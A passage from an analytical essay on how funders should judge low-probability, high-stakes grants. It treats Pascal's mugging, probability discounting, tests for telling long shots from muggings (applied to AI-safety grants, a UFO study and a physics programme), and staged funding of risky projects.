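Programme 1 is better than programme 2 if B happens and at least as good otherwise. But its chance of achieving 5 billion years is only 2%, so the funder ignores both B and C and calculates an expected lifespan of (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.98 = 1.03 billion years. With programme 2, the funder ignores only C. B now adds to the chance of 2 billion years, so the expected lifespan is (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.99 = 1.04 billion years. The funder chooses programme 2 because the extra years that programme 1 would achieve if B happened were too unlikely to count.

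### One grant or ten thousand

Kosonen replies more broadly that ignoring small differences can be disastrous when many people do it. Suppose an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless it is stopped, and 10 million defence systems each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping it. At least one system will almost certainly succeed if every operator fires, but none of them will fire if firing costs anything and they all ignore chances below 1 in 100,000.

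The same thing happens with grants. One grant with a one-in-a-million chance of success falls below a threshold of 1 in 100,000, so the funder should treat it as worthless. But if 10,000 such grants are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 = 1%,

which is a thousand times the threshold. Each grant is worthless, yet together they are well worth considering. Under expected value there is no such conflict, because 10,000 grants are worth 10,000 times as much as one.

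Twenty grants are enough to change the answer. Together they have a 1 in 50,000 chance of at least one success, which is above the threshold, so a funder who makes 20 such grants a year could approve them all as an annual programme but reject each one individually. Five grants a year would still fall below the threshold. It is hard to believe that a project's merit depends on whether the funder assesses it alone or together with others.

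Kosonen suggests that people should consider whether everyone's efforts together have a reasonable chance of making a difference. Assuming a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from AI, she estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower that risk by at least 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. If the risk is instead 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI experts, the reduction is 1 in 2,000, which is above both.

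One reader of *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's argument, asked why someone who judges actions by their results should care about this collective probability, since donors can't choose what everyone else does and their own donations change the outcome only slightly. Kosonen mentions several possible answers without committing to any. One is that people should follow the rules that would work best if everyone accepted them, and another is that a person's decision is evidence about what similar people will decide. She argues that discounting doesn't threaten longtermism if pooling makes sense, and that if pooling doesn't make sense, people should reject discounting because it leads to disasters like the asteroid.

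The reader was willing to accept the second possibility and doubted that such imaginary disasters matter much. But the objection is weaker for a single large funder, because it actually chooses all of its own grants. Monton takes a similar view of one person's decisions over time and thinks people should judge a series of similar choices together.

Pooling helps only if the grants can succeed independently. If 10,000 people pay the same mugger, the chance that he has magical powers is no higher than if one person pays. Similarly, 20 projects that rely on the same doubtful theory are closer to one long shot than to 20.

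### What the theories imply for real grants

A $1 million grant with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction would be excellent, at Linch's lowest price. It would save an expected 8,000 people now alive, compared with 500 for Coefficient Giving's safe grant. The table compares this long shot with the pint that Balfour's stranger asked for, which had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving humanity, and with the offer from Bostrom's mugger. The table uses a ceiling of 100 billion lives, a discounting threshold of 1 in 100,000, a background scale of a billion lives and *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5.

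| Theory | $1 million grant | Pint | Mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value without a ceiling | Fund | Buy | Pay |
| Expected value with a ceiling | Fund | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ignoring extreme outcomes | Fund | Buy | Refuse |
| Ignoring unlikely differences | Refuse, unless pooled | Refuse | Refuse |
| Stochastic dominance | Fund | Optional | Optional |
| Risk aversion | Fund, if extinction is the worst outcome | Buy, on the same condition | Refuse, until he offers over a million times as much |

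The theories mostly agree about the grant. Apart from the risk-averse theory, they would agree even more about projects with odds of one in ten or one in a hundred. A risk-averse funder would choose to prevent 500 deaths for certain over a 10% chance of preventing 10,000, because that chance is worth only 316 prevented deaths under that theory.

These approaches give different answers about the pint. Ignoring extreme outcomes rules out the mugger's extraordinary prize, but extinction is not an extreme outcome, so the funder still has to count a one-in-a-quadrillion reduction in its probability. This approach therefore can't block the argument that almost any act might save humanity. A ceiling can block it, but depends on an arbitrary limit. Ignoring unlikely differences also blocks it, but can make a funder choose the worse space programme. A funder who finds both unacceptable can reject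 the pint only by disputing the estimate.

Beckstead and Thomas show that averaging the theories, weighted by one's confidence in each, leads back to fanaticism. If a funder gives 99% of the weight to a theory with a ceiling and 1% to one without, the average has no ceiling either, and the mugger only has to promise about 100 times as much. Acting on whichever theory seems most likely avoids the problem, but a slight change in confidence could then reverse the decision.

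## How to tell a long shot from a mugging

Decision theorists disagree about whether to buy the pint, so people who argue about existential-risk grants have proposed simpler tests. Most look at where a proposal's numbers come from and how the applicant uses them. Each test has a good reason behind it but gives the wrong answer in at least one case.

### Whether the whole route is improbable

Yudkowsky thinks people misuse the term "Pascal's mugging" by applying it to any project in which a single donation is unlikely to make the difference. When a large effort either succeeds or fails as a whole, each extra dollar raises its chance of success only slightly, however promising the effort is. In his view, a proposal is a mugging only if both its whole route to saving humanity is improbable and its supporters use the size of the payoff to dismiss the question of whether the money would do more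 good elsewhere.

He applied this in an online argument about a talk on AI safety. The speaker had put an 80% chance on people eventually building advanced AI, an 80% chance on its killing everyone if it had no safeguards, a 40% chance on people managing to add safeguards, and a 30% chance on current work being the reason they managed. Together these give

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 7.7%.

Yudkowsky disputed some of the inputs but thought a chance of about 7% was reasonable to act on, much like the odds of an internet start-up. He would have disowned the argument if its best estimate had been 1 in 2,000, because he doesn't start long-term projects at such odds.

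Suppose the whole effort costs $10 billion. A donation of $1 million is one ten-thousandth of that, and its average share of the 7.7% is about 8 in a million. By Yudkowsky's test this isn't a mugging. A critic in the same argument pointed out that an average share isn't enough, because the donation matters only if humanity would survive with it and die out without it. An organisation that has achieved little so far may not make that difference.

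Yudkowsky's later pessimism raised another difficulty for the test. If humanity will almost certainly die out, every route to survival is improbable, and the test seems to exclude them all. In a discussion of "dying with dignity", one sympathetic reader answered that the test is for choosing among projects that protect the future. It is silly to fund a one-in-a-million idea while one-in-a-thousand ideas need money, but a 1-in-100 chance of survival would still be far too high for humanity to give up on.

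The test wrongly rejects asteroid searches, which were worth funding even though the chance of a large impact this century is far below 1 in 2,000. Its result also depends on how broadly someone describes the route. Balfour's mugger could present his pint as a small contribution to the respectable route of preventing engineered pandemics, and its tiny chance of success would then look like the small share any donation contributes. A funder has to assess the specific route this money would take, through one brewery's electricity bill.

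### Whether there is an argument besides the stakes

In a reply to critics of his views on shrinkage, Karnofsky wrote that an existential-risk charity deserves support only if it makes a strong overall case for its likely impact. Observing that even a tiny chance of success would have a high expected value doesn't count as such a case. A funder could extend this rule by crossing out every sentence in an application about how many people might live in the future and reading what is left. Since the stakes cancel between grants that protect the same future, this removes nothing the funder needs to choose among them.

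In *The nontrivial probability gambit*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) complains that longtermist arguments often have very little left after such a deletion. He quotes a blogger who allows a 0.01% chance that Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² future people is right. That leaves 10⁴⁸ expected people, so lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ still adds 10²⁸ expected lives. The calculation includes no evidence for the 0.01%. Thorstad thinks that most strong claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because there are countless such claims and they can't all be true. His example is a "time of carols", in which people spend the rest of history tied up and listening to Christmas carols, and he would readily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

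Thorstad also doubts the "time of perils", a claim that longtermists take seriously. In its stronger versions, existential risk is 10% to 20% this century, will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or longer. He sees no obvious reason to give that combination a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticized, replied that Thorstad had misread him. Thorstad had called the arguments for a time of perils "inconclusive", but Chappell's general point was that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enormous in expectation, so showing that the arguments are inconclusive isn't enough to dismiss the idea. Chappell's arithmetic is right, but somebody still has to show that the chance is 1%, as Thorstad argues.

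Thorstad adds that supporters can't keep using the same defence. If they answer eight independent objections by saying that each has at least a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all eight are wrong could be as low as 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even Monton's threshold for ignoring a probability.

Karnofsky's test works least well against a mugger who can invent convincing details. Besides citing the size of the future, Balfour's stranger can explain why the brewery makes vaccines, why £2 matters and why no other customer can help. Each added detail makes his story sound more like a plan, but also makes it less likely that the whole story is true. So the funder needs evidence that the mechanism exists, not just a description of it.

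### Whether the probability falls as the payoff grows

The mugger could not have persuaded Pascal by raising the prize if a prize ten times as large were always at most a tenth as probable. In a comment on Yudkowsky's original post, the economist Robin Hanson gave a reason to expect probabilities to fall this way. Suppose one person's choice decides the fate of *N* others. Only about one person in *N* can be in that position, so anyone told that they are in it should start by giving the claim a probability of about 1/*N*, a discount known as the leverage penalty.

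Let *a* be the chance that the rest of the mugger's story is true, and let *L* be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier it is if the listener really holds this position than if not. As long as *L* is much smaller than *N*, the expected number of people saved is about

*N* × *a* × *L* ÷ *N* = *aL*.

The number of victims cancels out, so a stranger who threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people is no more persuasive than one who threatens 3↑↑↑3. Only better evidence can strengthen his case. The case for Balfour's pint also weakens. The drinker gave the plague plot a one-in-a-billion chance, and allowed a one-in-a-million chance that his £2 would decide the fate of ten quadrillion people. If that second chance is instead one in ten quadrillion, the pint saves an expected billionth of a life.

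Giving the mugger's offer a minuscule prior probability becomes a problem if the mugger is telling the truth. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines a shabby stranger who offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5 and then makes a giant silhouette appear in the sky. A listener who initially gave the offer less than a one-in-a-googolplex chance of being real should apparently still think it is bogus. Even if the chance of hallucinating such a scene is only one in a billion, seeing it can multiply the odds by at most about a billion, which is far too little to overcome so low a prior.

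*Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) extends the story. A hole opens in the sky, an alien comes through, and the mugger pulls the listener into another dimension for several days of adventures that confirm everything he said. A listener who would believe the mugger by the end can't have started with a probability as low as the penalty requires.

Yudkowsky found the penalty unsatisfying for this reason but couldn't see a better starting point than combining it with a penalty for complicated hypotheses. The first penalty does little harm at the scale of ordinary existential risks. If an asteroid were on its way, a few nights of telescope observations could overcome odds of ten quadrillion to one against it.

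Hanson's reasoning also has a gap, because it depends on the number of people affected. Bostrom's mugger promised all 1,000 quadrillion happy days to Pascal himself, so there are no other people to make Pascal's position unusual. Counting days of life instead of people could repair the argument, though it is less obvious that a day of happiness can be in an unlikely position in the way a person can.

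### Whether people act on similar risks

Some people who work on existential risk call their own work a mugging because they put the danger at 1 in 1,000. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, replies that societies routinely guard against much smaller risks, and nobody feels cheated. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still train for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off, even though any one briefing reduces the chance of a crash by only a minute amount.

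Lewis suggests, as a cautious limit, that nobody should worry about a mugging when the probability is one in a million or higher. He leaves open whether lower probabilities count as muggings, though he says that 10⁻¹⁰ seems like one and that different rules may apply at 10⁻⁶⁰. He also notes that the answer depends on how one divides up a risk. He roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries an 8-in-a-million risk of injury. Someone who did so daily for 80 years would have about a one-in-five chance of injury.

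Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill make a similar comparison, which Thorstad quotes. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and few people would call wearing a helmet fanatical. They suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the chance scales with spending, a $1 million grant has a 1-in-100-million chance, which is a hundredth of Lewis's limit. The comparison therefore justifies a society's whole effort more easily than one donor's part in it.

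Chappell thinks it can be reasonable to act on even far smaller probabilities. He imagines larger and larger elections in which a vote has a 1-in-*N* chance of helping *N* people, and sees no size at which voting becomes foolish. If good astronomical data showed that a tracking programme had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, he would accept the calculation. He would be suspicious only of made-up probabilities that could be wrong by many factors of ten. Lewis agrees that this unreliability matters, but prefers to lower the unreliable estimate and then trust the lowered figure.

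Existential-risk estimates usually rest on weaker evidence than aviation-risk estimates do. If five inputs could each be wrong by a factor of ten, their product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000, so a chance estimated at one in a million might really be one in 100 billion. Experienced people can disagree widely even about a machine they built. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

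Price, a philosopher who used to direct a research centre on existential risk, argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He recognises that a mugger could exploit this, and his answer is to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He also thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Relying on expertise lets funders dismiss claims from random strangers, but it helps less when experts disagree.

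The clearest mistake in applying Lewis's test is to accept a high probability that nobody worked out. One proposal asks effective altruists to investigate UFOs. Its author argues that even a 0.1% chance of a breakthrough in physics or energy would justify looking, given the benefits and the little effort it takes to read public documents. That probability is a thousand times Lewis's limit, but an unidentified object isn't evidence of a new energy source. The author also uses 0.1% for the chance that scientists who reject materialism are right, which suggests that the figure just means "unlikely".

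### Whether the same rule would forbid seat belts

Kokotajlo used these comparisons to defend existential-risk work in general. He argued that it is hard to find a plausible rule that excludes such work without also excluding ordinary behaviour such as wearing a seat belt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. He called this "sheltering within the herd".

His seat-belt figure is easy to reconstruct. Americans suffer about 10 road deaths per billion miles, and going without a belt roughly doubles the risk, so a belt has about a one-in-a-million chance of saving its wearer's life on a 100-mile drive. But as one reader objected, the average American drives 10,000 miles a year. Over 50 years, or 500,000 miles, always wearing a belt has about a 1 in 200 chance of saving the driver's life.

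For AI, the same steps give much smaller figures. *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* puts a campaign volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Its guess for a talented person who spends a whole career on a catastrophic risk is 10 to 100 times lower.

| What the rule applies to | Chance that seat belts save a life | Chance of averting catastrophe through AI safety |
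|---|---|---|
| One act | 1 in a million (100-mile drive) | 1 in 10 billion ($10,000 donation) |
| One lifetime | 1 in 200 | Between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion (a career) |
| A whole society | Almost certain | At least 1 in 100,000 ($1 billion) |

Kokotajlo says that ignoring chances below 1 in 100,000 would rule out both the seat belt and the donation if we judge each occasion separately. If we instead judge a lifetime of similar choices together, the same threshold allows the seat belt but excludes the career. In every row, the seat belt is at least several thousand times more likely to make a difference, though the AI figures are only guesses and the donor's may be too low. Seat belts also have millions of separate chances to work, while extinction can happen only once.

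Voting is a better example for him. Lewis cites early work that puts the chance of casting the decisive vote between 1/n and 10/n, where n is the number of voters. With 150 million voters, someone who votes in 15 elections over a lifetime has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of ever casting it. A lifetime rule that excludes the AI career would therefore also exclude voting to change the result. Kokotajlo concedes that this wouldn't bother people who vote out of civic duty.

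A critic could also reject probabilities that lack good evidence, whatever their size. Seat belts and voting would pass this test, because road statistics support the first and statistical models the second, but much AI safety research might not. Kokotajlo answers that AI safety has some evidence and some expert support. He is right, but his defence then depends on how much of each it has.

These figures support a narrower conclusion than Kokotajlo's. He has a good argument against dismissing a project merely because one act has a small chance of success, but he hasn't shown that every reasonable rule protects existential-risk work. He says himself that his argument doesn't protect a project if its real chance of success is many orders of magnitude lower than its supporters think. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends a milder rule against the seat-belt objection. That rule ignores probabilities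 of around 10⁻²⁰, and everything in the table is far above that, so the rule wouldn't exclude any of it.

### Whether evidence would change the decision

Yudkowsky dislikes arguments that work however small the probability is, because they leave a person insensitive to the facts. A funder can check for this by asking what the applicant would have to learn before withdrawing the proposal. The funder can also ask whether, if a review halved the chance of success, the applicant would concede that the project was half as good or argue that the future is large enough to make up for it.

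One of Lewis's readers had seen the problem in school debates. A speaker gives a catastrophe a 1% chance. An opponent spends a minute arguing this down to 0.1% and another getting it to 0.01%, but has no time to make five more arguments of similar quality. The speaker then declares that even a 0.01% chance of catastrophe is terrible. The reader thought the audience should consider how low the estimate would have gone with more time. If the other five arguments had each worked as well as the first two, it would have reached one in a billion.

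This test can be unfair to honest projects because funders can't observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe. They must rely on evidence about earlier steps, such as whether a safety method works on today's models.

The test can also be too lenient. A funder could ring the brewery and ask whether it makes vaccines. If the answer made the story a million times less probable, the ten expected lives would fall to a hundred-thousandth of a life, and £2 would do more good if spent on malaria nets. Evidence could therefore reverse the decision to buy Balfour's pint, so the pint passes the test even though it is a mugging. The stranger who threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people fails, because he can add another arrow to the number whenever his victim's doubts grow.

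### Whether rivals have an equal claim

Thorstad compares the search for large payoffs to a "naming game" in which anybody can name another possibility with enormous stakes. One of Lewis's readers made this into a test, and would ignore reasoning that supports two incompatible actions equally well. For all Pascal knows, somebody out of sight will reward him with 100 quadrillion happy days if he *refuses* to pay. Opposite possibilities don't cancel automatically, so the test works only when the evidence for each is about equally weak.

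The UFO proposal does badly here. On much the same grounds, its author also recommends looking into suppressed cures for cancer, cars that run on water and science that takes spiritual reality seriously. A funder who accepts the reasoning for UFOs has no reason to reject these other projects. The author also says that breakthrough energy technology might be too dangerous to handle, and that effective altruists might then petition governments not to investigate it. The same speculation therefore supports both funding the research and campaigning to prevent it.

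In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2026) sets three conditions that should be met before a very large expected payoff sways anyone: a confident lower bound on the probability *p*, a confident upper bound on the impact *I*, and a search for other hypotheses with a similar or higher *pI*.

The upper bound stops a mugger from naming ever larger prizes, and the scan stops a funder from paying whoever asked first. But the bounds don't show that a project is worth anything. Even if *p* is at least 1% and *I* is at most a billion lives, *I* could be close to zero, and then *pI* would be too. So a funder also needs a lower bound on the impact, which Kent doesn't discuss. A scan is never complete, and waiting for a complete one would be foolish if an asteroid were two years away.

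### Kent's case for new physics

Kent proposes these conditions while advocating an unusual project of his own, a much larger effort to find physics beyond quantum theory. He argues that it could affect how AI development turns out.

Physicists still don't agree on how definite events arise from quantum probabilities, whether gravity obeys quantum theory, or how consciousness fits into the physical world. Kent thinks each problem is a separate reason to expect new physics. Some possible extensions of quantum theory would allow much more powerful computers. In an extreme case, solving a very hard problem would take little more work than checking the answer. Kent doubts any real device could be precise enough for that, but thinks a smaller improvement over quantum computers is plausible.

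He then supposes that humans have about 30 years left to direct fundamental physics before AI takes over. He thinks the only discoveries that could affect human welfare for longer than that are ones that change AI itself. If such a discovery is coming, he would rather humans make it while they are still designing AI systems and can build in safeguards than have AI make it later, when AI is redesigning itself and people have little influence.

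Kent gives his credences openly and expects many readers to find them high:

| Hypothesis | Kent's credence |
|---|---|
| Laws of nature that favour some whole histories of the universe over others | 25% |
| Gravity that doesn't obey quantum theory | 25% |
| Measurements that reveal more than quantum theory allows | 10% |
| Such measurements make computers much more powerful, in theory | 4% |
| They do so in practice, in the medium term | 1% |
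| New laws connected with consciousness | 20% |
| Such laws make it possible to detect consciousness with a meter | 15% |
| They make computers much more powerful, in theory | 12% |
| They do so in practice, in the medium term | 1% |

Kent defends the figures partly on the grounds that thoughtful physicists disagree about these questions, so nobody should be very sure that the others are wrong, and that scientists have usually been overconfident in the theories of their day. He also has a bet with another physicist, Renato Renner, about whether physics will go beyond the standard theory of quantum measurement by 2040. Kent wins 100 cases of wine if it does and loses one if it doesn't. The bet is favourable to him if he thinks the chance is greater than 1 in 101, so accepting it is only weak evidence that he believes it is anywhere near 10%.

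Unlike a Pascal's mugger, Kent has a record of responding to evidence. Twenty-five years earlier, he thought the most promising theories were those in which quantum states collapse spontaneously. Experiments have since ruled out so many versions that he now thinks the existing models are very likely wrong. Further experiments should be able to test some of the theories in which gravity isn't quantum.

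His next claim is harder to accept. He writes that even credences a thousand times lower would leave *pI* very large and justify supporting the research, provided that worries about Pascal's mugging don't require a drastic cut in the effective impact. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose useful post-quantum computing has a 1% chance of being possible in time, a $10 million programme has a 1% chance of making the difference between humans finding it first and AI finding it first, and humans finding it first lowers existential risk by one percentage point. The expected reduction is

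0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶,

or $1 billion per 0.01 percentage points, which is the highest price in Linch's range. If Kent's 1% is a thousand times too high, the price becomes $1 trillion. The programme would still save ten million expected lives if ten quadrillion are at stake, so *pI* is indeed very large, but a funder could buy the same reduction a thousand times more cheaply.

Kent also writes that it doesn't matter much for the argument whether the chance of human-level AI within a few decades is 1% or 99%. It matters a great deal to a funder, because at 1% the programme would offer about a hundredth of the value for money it would offer if such AI were certain. On this point Kent resembles the debater who was unmoved by losing two zeros.

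The discovery might also do harm. Kent says it could lead to a much more powerful form of machine learning. If humans make the discovery while they are still designing AI, AI companies get it too, perhaps before they know how to control the systems they already have. His preference for an early discovery makes sense if AI would otherwise make the same discovery later and if people can use the extra time to steer AI well. He acknowledges that expert opinion on the second point runs from "hubris to despair". If AI would not have found the new physics for a long time, the programme might bring dangerous AI closer. Kent doesn't estimate how likely this is, and his three conditions don't require him to, because they cover only the size of *p* and *I*, not whether the effect is good or bad.

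By his own standards, then, the case is unfinished. He gives credences but no lower bounds, calls the impact very large without bounding it, and lists the comparison with other risks among the questions still to answer. He says as much, describing the essay as a manifesto for research that would examine each hypothesis. His proposal looks like a long shot with a missing estimate of harm, not like a mugging. (That verdict is an inference. Kent asks for more work and doesn't claim to have passed.)

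### Five cases compared

The table applies the six tests to five proposals. Most verdicts are inferences from the wording of the tests and the figures above, because the people who proposed the tests didn't judge all these cases. The AI safety grant is for $1.8 million, the average size of Coefficient Giving's listed grants in 2025. At Linch's prices, it should lower existential risk by 0.2 to 2 in a million.

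| Test | Stranger threatening 3↑↑↑↑3 people | Balfour's pint | UFO study | Typical AI safety grant | Kent's physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the whole route reasonably probable? | Fails: needs magic powers | Fails: one in a quadrillion | Unclear: nobody has supported the 0.1% | Passes: AI may be dangerous and research may help | Borderline: about 1% for each kind of useful computing |
| Is there an argument besides the stakes? | Fails: he offers none | Fails: a detailed story without evidence | Fails: sightings don't show new energy | Depends on the proposal | Passes for the physics, weaker on the benefit to humanity |
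| Does it survive the leverage penalty? | Fails: extra victims add nothing | Fails: worth a billionth of a life | Fails: no evidence to offset the penalty | Unclear: evidence could offset it, but nobody has measured how much there is | Unclear: experiments could offset it but haven't yet |
| Is the chance at least one in a million? | Fails | Fails | Passes, on an invented number | Borderline | The discovery passes; one grant may not |
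| Would evidence change the decision? | Fails: he can name a larger number | Passes: ring the brewery | Fails: the author treats long odds as beside the point | Passes, if the applicant says which results would end the project | Mostly passes: Kent has given up theories after experiments |
| Has anyone compared rivals? | Fails: someone else may reward refusal | Fails: any purchase has a similar story | Fails: the same reasoning supports water-powered cars | Passes, if the funder has ranked it against other grants | Not yet: Kent asks for the comparison |

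Counting how many tests a proposal passes would be a mistake, because several of them check much the same thing, which is whether the probability is based on anything besides imagination. A proposal with a made-up probability can therefore fail several tests for one reason. The AI safety grant does fairly well, but half of its results depend on what the applicant wrote and how the funder chose. A proposal to the same fund that said only that AI might kill everyone, and that any help was therefore worthwhile, would do little better than the UFO study.

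### When no test separates them

All six tests need something outside the proposal to work with, such as data, a result that could arrive in time, or a rival with a weaker claim. If none of these exists, a funder can't tell a long shot from a mugging. (This too is an inference from how the tests work.)

Suppose a sincere astronomer wants $1 million to broadcast a message into space, asking any older civilisation how it survived its own dangerous technologies. The message might save humanity, but nobody can say whether the chance is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻²⁶, because nobody knows whether such civilisations exist or would answer. The funder therefore can't use the leverage penalty or Lewis's limit, and can't apply Yudkowsky's test because the route's probability is unknown. A reply would take at least decades, so the funder has to decide before any evidence arrives. Another astronomer could make an equally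 good argument for spending $1 million on a campaign for silence, in case the listeners are hostile.

A funder could work around any one of these difficulties alone. It could accept a rough probability if a pilot study would soon improve it, or a long wait if the probability came from good data. But the astronomer's application has all of these difficulties, so a mugger could submit it word for word. Learning that the astronomer is sincere would not help the funder judge whether anyone is listening.

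## How much to give, and in what stages

Suppose the houseplant has passed the earlier steps. The funder thinks it would lower existential risk if it did anything, and the estimated chance of success is based on evidence. The funder still has to decide how much to give and whether to pay it all at once.

### Why funders spread their money

People spread their savings across investments because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would please them. This kind of risk aversion matters much less for existential risk. If the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction, anyone who prefers survival should want the highest chance of it, however much they dislike gambling. Ten grants that each lower the risk by one in a million are then no better than one grant that lowers it by ten in a million.

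The usual reason to spread money is diminishing returns. A funder supports the best projects in a field first, so the next million dollars there does less good than the last. Suppose each additional $1 million lowers existential risk by the following amounts, in millionths:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional work | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
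| Long shots | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The funder should put each new million wherever it does the most good. With $3 million, everything goes to conventional work. With $6 million, long shots get $1 million, for a total risk reduction of 3.95 millionths. Spending all $6 million on conventional work would achieve 3.65, and an even split 3.6. With $8 million, long shots get $2 million. If money could be divided into any amount, the last dollar spent in each field would do equal good. The right share for long shots therefore depends on the budget and on which projects are available.

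The same distinction came up when a reader of *.01% Fund* objected that at $1 billion per 0.01 percentage points, removing one percentage point of existential risk would cost $100 billion. Linch replied that average and marginal benefits differ. The first $10 billion might fund excellent projects and the next billion much worse ones, and a funder can always decide not to expand.

Returns also fall when several projects attempt the same thing and only the best result gets used. Suppose the results in a field follow an exponential distribution, in which large results are rare but not extremely rare, with an average value of *v*. The expected value of the best of *n* results is

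*v* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*),

so the *n*th grant adds *v*/*n*. If one field's average is 5 and another's is 1, a funder with 30 grants should make 25 in the first and 5 in the second, where the last grant in each adds 0.2. But returns fall more slowly if results have a heavier tail. Under a power law with α = 2, the best split is about 29 to 1. A funder who really believes that rare hits do most of the good should therefore concentrate more on the better field.

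### Small donors and dominant funders

A $20,000 donation is too small to change the returns in a field that spends over $1 billion a year, so the donor should give it all to the best opportunity, whether or not that is a long shot. If conventional work does twice as much good per dollar as long shots, splitting the donation evenly does a quarter less good than giving it all to conventional work. But $20,000 could be the whole budget of a feasibility study, and once the study has enough money, any more should go elsewhere.

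A dominant funder, by contrast, has to spread its money even if it is indifferent to risk, because its own spending uses up the best projects. Coefficient Giving, for example, expects to provide more than half of the money that the main AI safety funders plan to give in 2026. Its mistakes also matter more, because an applicant it rejects may not find another funder.

A large funder might set aside a fixed amount for long shots if it thinks its reviewers mark down novel proposals. It should then be willing to leave some of the money unspent. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds speculative research, allows for this. In *Safeguarded AI*, it warns applicants to a programme on making AI-written software provably secure that it may make no awards in a given review cycle.

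### What a first study is worth

The houseplant costs $2 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Suppose the first $100,000 pays for a study that exposes a fatal flaw in 90% of cases and never rejects a sound idea. The funder pays the remaining $1.9 million only if the plant passes, so the expected spending is

$100,000 + 0.1 × $1,900,000 = $290,000.

The overall chance of success is still 1 in 10,000, because the study stops only projects that would have failed anyway. That chance now costs the funder about one-seventh as much, with the price per 0.01 percentage points of risk falling from $200 million to $29 million. Staging could even bring the houseplant project back within Linch's range after the tenfold shrinkage that led the funder to turn it down, since it would then cost $290 million per 0.01 points instead of $2 billion.

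A study has this value only if its result can change the funder's decision. A pass raises the chance of success to 1 in 1,000, which makes the remaining $1.9 million a bargain at $19 million per 0.01 points. After a fail, the funder can stop and save that money. A funder who would continue anyway, because the team is likeable or has already hired staff, gains nothing from the study.

The order of the steps also affects the cost. Suppose a $20,000 computer model has a 50% chance of showing that the plant could never clean air fast enough, whatever the laboratory results. Running the model before the $100,000 study gives an expected total cost of $70,000, compared with $102,000 if the study comes first. When tests are independent, the cheapest order starts with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to chance of exposing a flaw. Applicants may prefer to start with the step they are best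 at, which is often the one least likely to fail. If the houseplant's first step had a 90% chance of success and most of the doubt lay in the later steps, stopping after a failed first step would reduce expected spending only from $2 million to $1.81 million.

### When the study is wrong

Real studies are sometimes wrong. If one in ten flawed plants passes, expected spending rises from $290,000 to $461,000, still far less than $2 million. If the study instead rejects half of the sound ideas, the chance of success falls to 1 in 20,000 and expected spending falls to $195,000. The funder still gets about five times as much chance of success per dollar as without a study.

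That makes false rejections look almost harmless, and they nearly are if the funder can spend the savings on other projects that are just as good. A funder with plenty of money and few good proposals can't replace the ideas it loses. Let *v* be what the houseplant's expected risk reduction is worth to the funder in dollars, and *f* the share of sound ideas that the study rejects. The expected gain from staging is

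(1 − *f*) × (*v* − $190,000) − $100,000.

The funder should compare this with the gain from paying for everything at once, which is *v* − $2 million, or with zero if that gain is negative.

| What 0.01 points is worth to the funder | Value of the houseplant (*v*) | Gain from paying at once | Gain with a perfect study | Share of false rejections at which the study stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
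| $100 million | $1 million | None, so decline | $0.71 million | 88% |
| $200 million | $2 million | Zero | $1.71 million | 94% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $8 million | $9.71 million | 17% |

A first study is most useful for a borderline project, where even a crude test is better than none. For an excellent project, the study can save at most $1.71 million but could lead the funder to reject something worth $10 million. In that case, the funder should stop only if the first stage is a clear failure.

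False rejections are also hard to detect, because a project that stops early produces no later results that could show the funder was wrong. A funder could estimate how often they happen by choosing a few rejected projects at random and paying for the next stage anyway. This would be affordable for small laboratory studies, but not for projects whose next stage costs millions.

### Long shots that can't be staged

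A funder learns nothing from some projects until all the money is spent. The astronomer's broadcast is one, since sending a tenth of the message wouldn't reveal whether anyone was listening. Buying up the scarce equipment that AI development depends on is another. A funder who bought 10% of the machines would learn little about what would happen if one buyer owned nearly all of them, and sellers would notice the first purchases and raise their prices.

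Staging also fails when the first step is the dangerous one. A pilot release of an organism that spreads by itself is a full release, and a researcher who shares dangerous information with a few people can't be sure it stays with them. For projects like these, the funder has to judge the full cost and potential harm before paying anything.

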